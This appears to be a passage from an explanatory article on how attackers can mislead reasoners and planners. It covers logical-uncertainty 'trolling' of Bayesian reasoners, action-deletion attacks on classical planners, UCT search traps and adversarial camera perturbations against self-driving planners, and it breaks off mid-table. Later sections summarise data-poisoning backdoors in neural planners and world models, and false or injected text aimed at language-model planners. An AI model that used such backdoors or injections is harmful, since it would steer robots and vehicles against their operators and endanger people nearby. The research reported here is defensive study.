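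Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "if 1 + 1 = 2, the digit is a 7" is true, so the rule requires the reasoner to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner that always obeyed the rule would already know every theorem.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable probability function gives every theorem of PA a probability of 1. Some functions that do give every theorem a probability of 1 are computable "in the limit", meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right probability. But nobody can tell at any stage how close the current estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low.

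Demski and Garrabrant therefore require their reasoner to respect only propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". It gives "A or not A" a probability of 1 and "A and not A" a probability of 0, but it may not recognize that a deep theorem follows from the axioms. When it sees a proof of a theorem *t*, it updates by Bayes' rule, so its new probability for a statement *x* is its old probability for *x* given *t*, written P(*x* | *t*). It must also never give a theorem a probability of 0, since it could not then update on that theorem.

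Mercier and colleagues suggest that a reasoner that learns logically might only need to conclude B once it has learned A and "A implies B". Demski and Garrabrant's reasoner does this, but the attack still works on it.

### How a true theorem halves the odds

To lower the reasoner's belief in *x*, the attacker looks for a theorem *t* that the reasoner has not seen and to which it assigns a probability of at most 1/2 given *x* (P(*t* | *x*) ≤ 1/2). He then shows the reasoner "*x* implies *t*" rather than *t* itself. This implication is also a theorem, because any statement implies a true one.

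Suppose that *x* has a probability of 0.5 and that P(*t* | *x*) is exactly 1/2. The reasoner then has three cases to consider:

- *x* and *t* are both true (probability 0.25).
- *x* is true and *t* is false (probability 0.25).
- *x* is false (probability 0.5).

"*x* implies *t*" rules out only the second case, in which *x* is true and *t* is false. The remaining cases have a total probability of 0.75, and *x* is true in only 0.25 of that total. The probability of *x* therefore falls from one half to 0.25/0.75, or one third, and its odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2.

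The same calculation works for any starting belief. After the update, the odds of *x* are

P(*x* and *t*) / P(not *x*) = P(*t* | *x*) × P(*x*) / P(not *x*),

which is the old odds multiplied by P(*t* | *x*), and so at most half of them. The updated reasoner still meets all the conditions, so the attacker can find another theorem and do it again. Starting from a probability of 0.5, ten such theorems leave odds of at most 1 to 1,024, a probability below 0.1 percent. To raise the belief in *x*, he uses the same trick on "not *x*".

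The attack needs a suitable *t* at every step, and one always exists because no program can separate the theorems of PA from the statements that PA refutes. Such a program would always halt, answer yes to every theorem and no to every refutable statement, and could answer either way for the rest. But the self-reference trick from the previous section gives a statement D that means "the program answers no to D". If the program answers yes, D is false and PA can refute it by working through the program's steps, so the answer should have been no. If the program answers no, D is true and PA can prove it in the same way, so the answer should have been yes.

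Now suppose that no suitable *t* existed, so that the reasoner gave every theorem a probability above 1/2 given *x*. It would have to give every refutable statement a probability below 1/2, because the negation of a refutable statement is a theorem. Anybody could then separate theorems from refutable statements by running the reasoner's own program and seeing on which side of 1/2 each probability fell. Since that is impossible, some theorem has a probability of at most 1/2 given *x*. (This assumes that the program computes exact probabilities. If it can only approximate them, the bound is very slightly above 1/2 and the attack very slightly slower.)

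The attack depends on withholding *t* itself. Suppose the reasoner thinks *t* has a probability of 1/2 whether or not *x* is true. Learning "*x* implies *t*" lowers its belief in *x* from 1/2 to 1/3, but if it then sees a proof of *t*, its belief returns to 1/2. If it had seen *t* first, the implication would have added no information, and its belief would have stayed at 1/2. As with the six product reviews, the order would stop mattering once the reasoner had seen everything, but PA has infinitely many theorems, so the attacker can always produce another implication before the reasoner has seen the last *t* proved.

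The attacker does not have to keep other people's theorems away from the reasoner. Demski showed how to insert extra theorems into any existing sequence, in rounds, so that some beliefs never settle. In the *n*th round, the attacker takes the first *n* vulnerable statements, halves the odds of each one *n* times, and then doubles them *n* times. The reasoner's probabilities for some statements that PA can neither prove nor refute then swing back and forth forever, coming ever closer to 0 and to 1. Demski proved this for a reasoner that updates on the fact that *t* is provable, rather than on *t*, and that takes whatever is provable to be true, so taking account of the discovery of a proof does not help.

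The attack works on statements that somebody will later prove or refute, as well as on those that nobody can ever settle. An attacker could make the reasoner nearly certain that a conjecture is false the day before its proof comes out, then profit by betting against the reasoner.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in the proof has the reasoner's program and a record of every theorem it has seen, so he can calculate its current probabilities. He goes through the theorems of PA one by one, calculates P(*t* | *x*) for each, and stops at the first for which this is 1/2 or less. He needn't know whether *x* is true. The search always ends, but the proof gives no limit on how long it takes, and every step involves running the reasoner's own calculations, which may be slow.

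Demski wanted to find a reasoner that only an attacker with more computing power could mislead. Its owner could then protect it by using more computation for its beliefs than for the prover that supplies its theorems. He thought such a result unlikely but had not ruled it out.

In practice, an attacker could succeed with much less knowledge, without seeing the program. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a good reasoner should treat distant digits of π as if they were random, unless it has a quick way to predict them. The attacker can compute a distant digit and prove either "*x* implies that this digit is even" or "*x* implies that this digit is odd", whichever is true. If the reasoner gives each parity a probability of 1/2 and treats the digits as independent, ten such proofs bring the odds of *x* down to 1 to 1,024. The attack works more reliably when the reasoner's beliefs about digits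 are more sensible.

A human mathematician would not be misled by this, because she would notice that *x* plays no part in the proof. A reasoner that updates only on the statement "*x* implies *t*" doesn't take that into account. But it can't ignore such theorems, because surprising consequences are sometimes a good reason for doubt. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that a solid ball can be cut into a few pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. The theorem depends on the axiom of choice, so learning of it may reasonably make someone less confident of the axiom.

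Demski worried less about attackers than that a reasoner might mislead itself through its own choice of what to prove next. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* describes mathematicians as updating a web of beliefs after each proof or disproof, then using the updated beliefs to guide what they explore next. Somebody who doubts *x* may spend her time deriving odd consequences of it. Each one she derives lowers her belief in *x* further, although the same effort spent on "not *x*" might have raised it again.

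One reader of Demski's proof asked what would happen if the prover always followed "*x* implies *t*" with "not *x* implies *t*". Together the two are equivalent to *t*, so the reasoner would end up with the same beliefs as if it had been shown a proof of *t*. Its beliefs would still swing, but they might stay within some range. This would require a search order designed for balance, whereas a search heuristic normally picks whatever looks most promising.

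### Eisenstat's lottery of theorems

Sam Eisenstat found a Bayesian reasoner that resists the attack, and Demski published it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* in 2018. The reasoner treats the theorems it sees as random draws from a fixed distribution, μ, which gives every sentence a positive probability. Sentences are drawn one at a time, and the reasoner discards any that contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic alone. Its probability for a sentence S is the probability that S is eventually drawn.

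Demski had already proposed drawing sentences this way. Eisenstat proposed treating the sequence of draws as the order in which proofs arrive. When the reasoner sees its fifth theorem, it updates on "the fifth draw was *t*", not just on "*t* is true".

As long as the theorems so far do not settle S by propositional logic, S could be the next draw, so its probability is at least μ(S). "Not S" could also be next, so the probability of S is at most 1 − μ(not S). No choice of theorems can push the belief in S outside these limits. If μ gives S and "not S" a chance of 1 percent each, the belief in S stays between 1 and 99 percent until the theorems settle S.

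A small example shows how the attack slows down. Suppose the only sentences left to draw are S, ten other statements *t*₁ to *t*₁₀, and the negations of all eleven, all equally likely. The attacker proves "S implies *t*₁". Four of the possible draws now bear on S. Drawing S makes it true, while drawing "not S" or "not *t*₁" makes it false. Drawing *t*₁ satisfies the implication whether or not S is true, so S and "not S" are equally likely again. The probability of S is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2, or 3/8. The same reasoning gives the other figures in the last column below. The middle column is for a reasoner that updates on the theorems themselves and gives each *t* a probability of 1/2.

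| Theorems of the form "S implies *t*" shown | Belief in S when updating on the theorem alone | Belief in S under Eisenstat's lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 29.2% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 16.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |

The attacker can still lower the belief, but each theorem lowers it by less than the one before, because the implications never reduce the chance that S itself comes up next. In this example that chance is 1 in 22, so the belief can't fall below about 4.5 percent.

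Readers objected that these limits are weak for most sentences. The chances in μ add up to 1, so fewer than 1,000 sentences can have a chance above 0.1 percent. For all the others, an attacker may be able to push the belief below 0.1 percent, or above 99.9 percent if the negation has the small chance. It also seems arbitrary to protect a few sentences so much better than others that say nearly the same thing. Another reader wondered whether beliefs mean anything if an attacker can move them within such a range.

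The reply was that the beliefs still converge, whatever order the theorems come in. Suppose no theorem will ever settle S. Some finite set of unsettled sentences includes S and "not S" and covers nearly all of μ's weight on unsettled sentences. The sentences in this set have only finitely many combinations of true and false, so the theorems eventually stop ruling out combinations. After that, a new theorem can affect S only through sentences outside the set, and one of those is very unlikely to come up before S or "not S" does. The belief in S therefore converges to a value that depends only on which theorems eventually appear, not on their order.

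That answers the worry about beliefs that swing forever, but it does little to help a reasoner that has to act next week, because the attacker still controls what the reasoner believes when it acts, within the limits that μ sets.

The reasoner's protection also limits what it can learn. However many theorems against S it sees in a row, it still assumes that the next one will come from the same lottery. It never takes into account that somebody might be choosing them, and it can't learn that a certain kind of theorem tends to come up. One commenter who defended the construction called this way of avoiding the attack "a bit cheaty".

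Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tried to let the reasoner learn such patterns. The method draws small programs at random and uses each one as a rule that accepts or rejects a list of theorems within a time limit. It throws out any rule that runs over time, rejects the theorems seen so far, or would reject both S and "not S" as the next entry. When the surviving rules disagree about S, the combined weight of the rules on each side sets the odds. Rules that mathematics obeys should eventually outweigh the others, but Appel only sketched the arguments for this. Appel also soon noticed that a rule can fit every theorem so far and still one day reject both S and "not S", so the reasoner would come to expect even a good rule to stop applying eventually. The rules can also depend on the order of the theorems, which might again give an attacker something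 to exploit.

### Betting on theorems

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues had published two years before Eisenstat's construction, takes a different approach. Their reasoner's beliefs are prices in a market. A share in S pays $1 if S is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents means a belief of 75 percent. Each day, the market receives a few more theorems, and traders then buy and sell. A *logical inductor* is a market in which no trader who uses an efficient strategy and takes a limited risk can make unlimited profits. (Efficient here means that the time needed to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some power of the number of days.)

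This rules out endless manipulation. If an attacker could keep making the price of S fall below 30 cents and then rise above 70 cents forever, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining at least 40 cents each time and never risking more than 30. No trader can do this forever in a logical inductor, so the price of every statement eventually settles.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a computable logical inductor for every computable schedule of theorems, including a hostile one. This holds even if the attacker reacts to the market's prices, provided that he is a program and each day's prices depend only on the theorems released so far, because he and the market together then produce a computable schedule. The market can also learn patterns, which Eisenstat's reasoner cannot. If a program only ever produces outputs in a certain range, the prices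 come to reflect this well before anyone has checked each output.

The drawback is speed, because the algorithm's guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. An attacker might therefore cause many swings before the probability settled. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Eisenstat's reasoner at least has a known limit on every day. Logical induction also doesn't specify what a reasoner should think about next. A reasoner that chose its proofs badly might hold a misleading belief for a very long time, though it would not swing between belief and doubt forever.

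### Allowing for the attacker's motives

An obvious response is that the reasoner should ask why it is seeing these theorems, just as a reader of product reviews should ask who put the good ones first. Someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested this to Demski.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a salesman with a box that may contain a diamond. He must tell the truth, but he chooses which facts to mention. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. A customer who can't inspect the box should consider both what the salesman said and what he would have said if the box were empty.

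In the mathematical case, a reasoner that knew the attacker wanted it to doubt *x* would have almost no reason to change its mind when shown another theorem "*x* implies *t*". Demski and Garrabrant proved that the attacker can find such a theorem whether *x* is true or false, so the reasoner would have expected one either way.

Usually, though, the reasoner doesn't know who is choosing the evidence or why. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* gives the example of two camps of news sources, each trying to persuade the reader. Each camp contains some reliable sources, which report accurately but selectively, and the reader doesn't know which they are. A reader persuaded by one camp will trust most of its sources and distrust most of the other camp's. The reader therefore has to judge the facts and the sources at the same time.

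In 2020, Demski argued that no program can do this in full generality. The argument concerns a listener who believes that a speaker is honest, so that if the speaker says S, the listener gives S a probability of 1. The listener also gives some positive probability to every computable rule the speaker might use to choose what to say. One such rule is to recite the theorems of PA forever. If the speaker follows it, the listener's confidence in this rule eventually rises above 1/2. The listener must then give every theorem a probability above 1/2 of being said at some point and, believing the speaker honest, a probability above 1/2 of being true. Every refutable statement then has a probability below 1/2. The listener's beliefs would therefore separate theorems from refutable statements, which no program can do.

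Another commenter replied that the problem comes from expecting the listener to work out everything the speaker will ever say, which nobody could do for a speaker as complicated as themselves. He thought honesty and selection had little to do with it. Demski answered that Bayesian reasoning requires this, because a Bayesian reasoner that believes a hypothesis must already believe everything the hypothesis implies. But he agreed that the result was better understood as a limit on attempts to give Eisenstat's reasoner a richer ability to learn.

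The argument rules out a listener who considers every possible speaker and draws every conclusion at once. It allows a listener who considers only speakers whose next statement it can predict within a fixed time, much as Appel's rules must give their verdict within a time limit. Such a listener could learn to discount an attacker it can predict in that time, but an attacker whose method takes longer to work out could still mislead it.

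## Planners steered into costly routes

The reasoners in the last two sections are mainly theoretical, but robots, factories and airports already use planning software. Researchers have measured how much damage an attacker can do to it.

A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Vie and colleagues give the example of delivering packages by air. A *state* records where every plane and package is. An *action*, such as loading a package or flying a plane to another city, turns one state into another and has a cost. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs. In principle, one could draw every state as a dot and every action as an arrow, then find the lowest-cost path to the goal. But even a Rubik's cube has more than 43 quintillion states, so planners explore a little at a time. Their search heuristic estimates the remaining cost from each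 state to the goal.

Planners can use that estimate in different ways. Suppose a planner has two unfinished plans. Plan X has cost 6 so far and needs an estimated 3 more, while plan Y has cost 2 so far and needs an estimated 5 more. *Greedy best-first search* compares only the estimates, so it extends X. A* (pronounced "A star") adds the cost so far to the estimate, which gives 9 for X and 7 for Y, so it extends Y.

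If the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost, the first complete plan that A* accepts always has the lowest possible cost. Straight-line distance is such a heuristic in a maze, because no route is shorter than the straight line. An attacker who could only rearrange A*'s search could slow it down but could not make it accept a higher-cost plan. Greedy search has no such guarantee because it returns the first plan it completes, so its search order can determine the plan's cost.

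### Removing actions and adding walls

Vie and colleagues' attacker makes plans more expensive by deleting a few of the planner's actions or, in a maze, by adding a wall. The obvious way to choose a deletion is to find the agent's plan, then delete each of its actions separately and replan each time. For a plan of 50 actions, that takes 51 runs of the planner, and trying every pair takes 2,451. Vie and colleagues prove that finding the most damaging set of deletions is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly on every large problem.

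As a shortcut, they learned from small problems. For the maze attack, they generated 500 random 15-by-15 mazes and found the most damaging wall in each by trying every square on the agent's path. They then stored the 3-by-3 block of squares around that wall, called a window, and counted rotated copies as the same window.

In a new maze, the attacker follows the agent and predicts that it will move next to the neighbouring square with the lowest estimated distance to the goal. If the block around that square matches a stored window, the attacker puts a wall in the middle. The agent then has to find another way using D* Lite, a relative of A* that repairs a route whenever the map changes.

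An attack succeeded if it lengthened the agent's route or left it with no route at all:

| What the attacker knew | Success with one wall | Success with two walls | Average extra steps, one wall | Average extra steps, two walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heuristic and the agent's next move | 66.9% | 82.7% | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| The heuristic only | 57.5% | 79.7% | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Neither | 60.4% | 82.8% | 2.5 | 5.5 |

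(Elsewhere in the paper, the success rates for the attacker who knew neither are 56.5 and 79.0 percent.)

Knowing the agent's next move helped the attacker when it had only one wall. Knowing only the heuristic gave no clear advantage over guessing it. The agent used straight-line distance, while the attacker that had to guess counted horizontal and vertical steps. Vie and colleagues suggest this guess often predicted the right move because an agent in a maze has few moves to choose from.

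The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the attacker who had to guess used only the 45 windows that had proved damaging most often, while the others used 231. Better windows may have made up for a worse prediction. Still, an operator could not count on protecting this agent by keeping its heuristic secret.

The second set of tests used Fast Downward, a general-purpose planner that can handle any problem written in a standard planning language. The attacker knew the starting state and the goal but not how Fast Downward worked. Before Fast Downward began, the attacker explored the problem with a simpler planner and deleted actions wherever it came across a stored window. Here a window was a short chain of states and actions. The results with up to four deletions varied a good deal by type of task:

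| Task | Success rate | Average added cost where a plan remained |
|---|---|---|
| Airport (ground traffic at Munich) | 100% | No plans remained |
| Openstacks (scheduling factory orders) | 100% | No plans remained |
| Floortile (robots painting floor tiles) | 95.0% | 5.1 |
| Barman (a robot mixing drinks) | 85.7% | 8.6 |
| Hiking (organising a walking trip) | 75.0% | 1.1 |
| Tetris (moving blocks on a grid) | 70.6% | 16.5 |
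| Data-network (processing data across servers) | 41.7% | 73.8 |

The paper also gives the data-network success rate as 58.3 percent. Either way, these tasks were the hardest to disrupt, and Vie and colleagues think this is because they split into independent parts. If an attacker disrupts the delivery of one package, the planner can usually keep its plan for the others. The airport tasks were much more fragile, and two deletions were enough to leave each one without a solution.

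### How much of this is search order?

As in the example of the blown-up bridge, most of this damage comes from changing which plans exist. Suppose the lowest-cost plan costs 20 and the planner finds one that costs 22. After the attack deletes some actions, the lowest-cost remaining plan costs 26 and the planner finds one that costs 30. The planner's cost has risen by 8. Any planner would face 6 of that increase because of the deleted actions. The other 2 comes from the search, which now misses the lowest-cost plan by 4 instead of 2. Vie and colleagues compare only the planner's own costs before and after the attack, 22 and 30 here, so their results don't separate the two effects.

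D* Lite always takes a shortest route on the map it has, so the order in which it examines routes should add no distance. An attacker can still make the agent travel farther by letting it approach a gap before closing the gap. But that extra distance depends on when the agent learns about the wall, and examining the routes in another order would not have helped.

The clearest sign of an order effect in the paper is that the attack sometimes helped the planner. With six deletions, the average cost of the data-network plans fell by 7. Deleting actions can never make the cheapest plan cheaper, so the improvement must have come from the search. Vie and colleagues attribute it to the deletions forcing Fast Downward to explore good regions it had wrongly skipped. Fast Downward does not guarantee a cheapest plan in this setting. The heuristic also gave many data-network states the same score, and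 the planner broke these ties at random, which made its path hard to predict. If deletions can accidentally lead a search to better plans, an attacker might be able to use them to steer it towards worse ones, but these experiments do not test that separately.

False information about the world can have the same effect as a deletion. Vie and colleagues mention the artist Simon Weckert, who carried 99 phones along an empty street. Mapping software registered the phones as a traffic jam and sent drivers elsewhere. *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Szvoren, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attack on a robot that plans with A*. Malicious software tried an obstacle at every point along the robot's path and added the most disruptive one to the robot's internal map.

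In a simulated warehouse, the false obstacle delayed the robot by 36 percent on average, or about 18 seconds. The delay depended heavily on the surroundings. In tests with a real four-legged robot, an obstacle in a tunnel delayed it by about 10 seconds, while one at a simple turn made almost no difference. As with D* Lite, the search worked correctly, and A* found a shortest route on a false map.

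### Cheap actions that lead nowhere

An attacker could exploit search order more directly by adding actions instead of deleting them. *Surrogate Search As a Way to Combat Harmful Effects* (Cushing, Benton and colleagues, 2017) describes how planners get trapped when some actions cost almost nothing compared with others. The paper involves no attacker, but it shows how a planner can use up its whole search budget in a useless region while a good plan is a few steps away.

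They illustrate the trap with a counter, which is easier to picture as a dial with 1,024 positions, numbered 0 to 1,023 in a circle. The dial starts at 0, and the planner has to bring it to 1,022. Each click costs 1, except that a click between 0 and 1,023, in either direction, costs 512. Turning the dial backwards takes two clicks and costs 513, while turning it forwards takes 1,022 clicks and costs 1,022.

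If the heuristic gives every position the same estimate, A* examines positions in order of their cost so far. Positions 1 to 511 all cost less to reach than the first backward click, so A* examines them all before it tries going backwards. Breadth-first search, which counts clicks instead of costs, finds the goal within the first five positions it examines, because only four other positions lie within two clicks of the start. On a dial with a billion positions and a backward click that costs half a billion, A* would need about half a billion steps, while breadth-first search would still need at most five.

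The dial passes the test for an order effect. The actions, their costs and the goal are the same for both searches. With a budget of 100 positions, one search finds the cheapest plan and the other finds nothing. (The click-counting search does not yet know that its plan is the cheapest. Proving that takes a long time with either method.)

Few real problems contain a single path as long as the dial's, but a branching search can get trapped much faster. Suppose a planner can always take either of two actions that cost 1, but every useful plan needs an action that costs 20. If every sequence leads to a different state, there are more than a million sequences of up to 19 cost-1 actions, and each costs less than the single cost-20 action. A planner guided by cost examines all of them before it explores what the cost-20 action makes possible. A heuristic can prevent this only if it takes into account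 that the cost-20 action is necessary.

Cushing and colleagues tested this on LAMA, the leading planner in the cost-sensitive part of a 2008 international competition. LAMA had to bring airline passengers together in one city. Each flight had a cost of 7,000 or 10,000 and boarding a plane had a cost of 1, so there were countless low-cost ways to move passengers on and off planes. With more than about eight passengers, LAMA found a first plan by greedy search but could not complete any of the later stages meant to improve it.

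The researchers then changed the heuristic so that it still looked for a low-cost plan but counted the plan's actions instead of adding up their costs. The new version found the same first plan, then found better ones. Its competition score, which measures plan quality, rose from 70.8 to 83.0 percent on these tasks and from 79.2 to 93.6 percent on tasks about running lifts. On woodworking tasks, where the costs were more alike, the score fell from 76.6 to 64.1 percent.

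Cushing and colleagues also mention a method that could serve as an attack. It adds a large Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves discs between pegs, to any planning problem and gives the puzzle's moves almost no cost. This would slow down a planner guided by cost, even one with a perfect heuristic for the puzzle. Someone who could add items to a factory's task list might do this deliberately. Every original plan would still exist at its original cost, so all the harm would come from the search order and the budget.

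A planner that counts actions would avoid this decoy, but an adaptive attacker could add a short, high-cost plan, which that planner would tend to find first. LAMA keeps searching for lower-cost plans after finding one, so the harm would depend on how soon it had to stop.

### Attacks on learned heuristics

Many newer planners use a neural network to judge which states or plans look promising. Because the network may overestimate the remaining cost, A* is no longer guaranteed to find a lowest-cost plan. In *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2024) planted a backdoor, hidden behaviour triggered by a certain pattern in the input, in a version of A* that uses a learned heuristic. When a small square appeared on the map, the planner sent the robot to a place the attacker had chosen, kept it in one area, or made it travel back and forth between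 two distant places.

The backdoor worked on 94 to 97 percent of attempts on maps outside the network's training data. An attacker could plant it by corrupting 5 percent of that data. Without the square on the map, the planner's paths were less than 3 percent longer than before, so its owner would have had little reason for suspicion. In one test, the backdoor still worked more than 91 percent of the time after further training on clean data. The attack was also easier because the planner, if it ran out of steps, returned a path to the last place it had examined. This meant the heuristic could affect the robot's destination as well as its route.

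A more recent attack needs no access to the training data. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) targeted four planners for self-driving cars. Three choose from a fixed list of 4,096 to 16,384 possible paths, and the fourth, DiffusionDrive, starts with a smaller set and refines it. Each planner uses camera images to give every path a learned score, then follows the path with the highest score.

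The attacker changes each pixel of the front camera's image by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, which is too little for a person to notice easily. The attacker uses full knowledge of the network to work out which changes would push the car towards driving fast into traffic, leaving the road or braking suddenly. This takes one or two seconds on an ordinary graphics card. In a separate, harder test, the researchers designed a single patch to work in every scene and pasted it onto the images of nearby vehicles.

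| Planner | Collisions without attack | Collisions with altered camera image | Collisions without patch | Collisions with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

Bouzidi and colleagues also report a 100 percent success rate for the altered images on all four planners. The collision rates are better evidence, because in a test on a single drive, a patch of random colours also had a 100 percent success rate against GTRS-Aug without causing any more collisions.

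This attack isolates the heuristic better than deleting actions does, because the three planners with fixed lists choose from the same paths before and after it. The attack works because the planners accept the top-ranked path without further checks. They score every path, so it does not exploit early stopping. A sound checker after the ranking would stop the attack, and Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding a safety filter there. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense already include predicted collisions in their scores, but those predictions come from the same camera images, so the attacker can distort them too. A useful check would need another source of information about the road.

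Searching for longer does not solve the problem either. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The planner tries out random plans in the world model, keeps those with the best predicted outcomes, and samples new plans similar to them. When a red patch appeared in the camera image, the corrupted model made the attacker's chosen action look good, and the planner found that action by itself. On a task where a robot pushes an object, the success rate fell from 82 percent to about 1 percent. In tests with a robot arm, the planner closely followed the attacker's choice on more than 81 percent of the steps where the patch was visible, even when the number of search rounds was varied tenfold and the number of plans per round fourfold.

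A longer search can do harm even without an attacker. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested planners that use learned world models on three tasks. On one, the success rate peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds of search and fell to 28 percent after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling. The extra search had found plans whose cost the model had underestimated. On the other two tasks, success fell by only 3 or 4 percentage points. When a planner uses the same learned cost to guide its search and evaluate the result, a longer search gives it more chances to find the model's mistakes.

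Language models can plan in a similar way. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes systems in which a language model proposes several next steps and a heuristic guides the choice among them. These systems use breadth-first search, depth-first search or Monte Carlo tree search. An attacker could try to make a bad partial plan look promising to such a system, as Bouzidi and colleagues did with driving paths.

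Two recent attacks on language-model planners change the planner's information or goals rather than the order in which it considers plans. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) gave false descriptions of the surroundings to language models that plan for robots. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced the plan the attacker wanted 99 percent of the time, but only 46 percent of the attacks succeeded when the robot tried to carry out the plan, often because an object was missing or out of reach. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) planted misleading text among the documents and tool results that a planner reads, and the results varied widely between models. One version of this attack changes the order of the tasks in the finished plan, which is different from changing the order in which the planner considers possible plans.

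## Go programs that examine the losing move first

Monte Carlo tree search, which some language-model planners use, became well known through programs that play Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The game has roughly 10^172 possible positions, so a program has to choose which moves to examine.

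KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers first attacked it in 2022. It chooses with a neural network that has two outputs, usually described as two networks. The *policy network* proposes moves by giving each one a probability, and the *value network* estimates the chance of winning from a position. The search then repeats three steps:

1. It starts at the current position and follows the most promising move for each player in turn, until it reaches a position that is not yet in its tree.
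2. It adds that position to the tree and runs the network on it.
3. It updates the average value of every position along the path.

Each round of these steps is a *visit*, and the program's budget is the number of visits it can make before each move. When the budget runs out, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits. Unlike the buyer in the car lot, it doesn't stop at the first acceptable move, but it is unlikely to play a move that gets few visits.

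The exact rule for "most promising" is the program's search heuristic. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe it as choosing the move with the highest value of

average value + α × policy probability × √(visits to all moves from here) / (1 + visits to this move),

where α is a constant that controls how much the search explores. Suppose that α is 1 and there are only two moves. Move A has a policy probability of 0.98, an average value of 0.6 and 97 visits. Move B has a policy probability of 0.02, an average value of 0.5 and 3 visits. A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.55, so A gets the next visit. If the averages stay the same, B has to wait for its fourth visit until the total reaches about 740. If B is the winning move and its value only becomes clear several moves later, a program with a budget of 500 visits will miss it.

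### A tree that hides the best branch

An older version of the method, called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), needs no neural network. It chooses the move with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln *p* / *n*),

where *p* is the number of visits to the current position and *n* is the number of visits to the move. The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected. It grows slowly while the search goes elsewhere, so UCT eventually returns to every move.

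Eventually finding the best branch can take a very long time. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a tree in which early rewards keep the search away from the best branch. In a version with ten steps, the search can leave or continue at each step. Leaving at the first step gives a reward of 0.9, leaving at the second gives 0.8, and so on down to 0 at the tenth. Continuing at all ten steps gives a reward of 1.

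Suppose the search always tries leaving before going on. Until it finds the reward of 1, going on from the first step yields at most 0.8, while leaving always yields 0.9. UCT therefore goes on only when the bonus for going on is at least 0.1 larger than the bonus for leaving. Once the second step has been visited 4,000 times, UCT won't visit it again until the first step has had at least e^20 visits, or about 485 million. The same happens at the second step, where leaving yields 0.8 and going on yields at most 0.7, and at every step after that.

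The 2007 proof contained an error for rewards between 0 and 1. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected it and extended the result to the selection rule that AlphaGo and its successors use. For UCT, the minimum number of visits is a tower of exponentials (e to the power of e to the power of e, and so on) whose height grows with the depth of the tree. The AlphaGo rule does better but still badly. If the policy network gives both moves equal probability and the tree has depth *D*, the search needs at least

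2^(2^*k*) visits, where *k* is *D* − 1 − 2 log₂(*cD*) rounded down

and *c* is half the exploration constant. With a depth of 20 and *c* = 2, *k* is 8 and the minimum is 2^256, or about 10^77 visits. Breadth-first search would find the reward of 1 after examining at most about two million nodes, which is the whole tree.

This is an order effect, since the tree and its rewards are the same for both searches. Someone who could set the rewards along a few early branches could hide the best branch from UCT without changing that branch. The proof assumes that the search keeps returning to finished branches. A program that recorded finished branches and skipped them would avoid this problem, although Orseau and Munos point out that this would not work in an infinite tree.

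Grill, Valko and Munos (2016) describe UCT's general weakness in *Blazing the trails before beating the path*. UCT can search very deep in the branches that look best and miss a narrow good path inside a branch that looks poor. Sampling every branch equally avoids this but wastes effort on easy problems. Coquelin and Munos found the same trade-off when they gave UCT a much larger bonus near the top of the tree. The new version had a far better worst case, but if one branch contained only zeros and the other only ones, it would divide its visits almost equally between them for a time that grows exponentially with the tree's depth.

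### Traps in chess

Real games also contain positions that UCT misjudges. In chess, one careless move can allow the opponent to force checkmate. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, call the position after such a move a *search trap* and define its level as the depth of the opponent's winning strategy. In the 200 grandmaster games they examined, about 12 percent of the positions after 47 half-moves (moves by either side) had at least one move that led into a trap of level 5 or less.

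The traditional method for chess, minimax search, examines every move and every reply down to a fixed depth and assumes that both players choose their best options. It always finds a level-5 trap if it looks six half-moves ahead. Ramanujan and colleagues gave UCT the same number of positions to examine. Values ran from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the move into a trap should have had a value close to −1. UCT's values on four boards were:

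| Level of the trap | UCT's value for the move it ranked best | UCT's value for the move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
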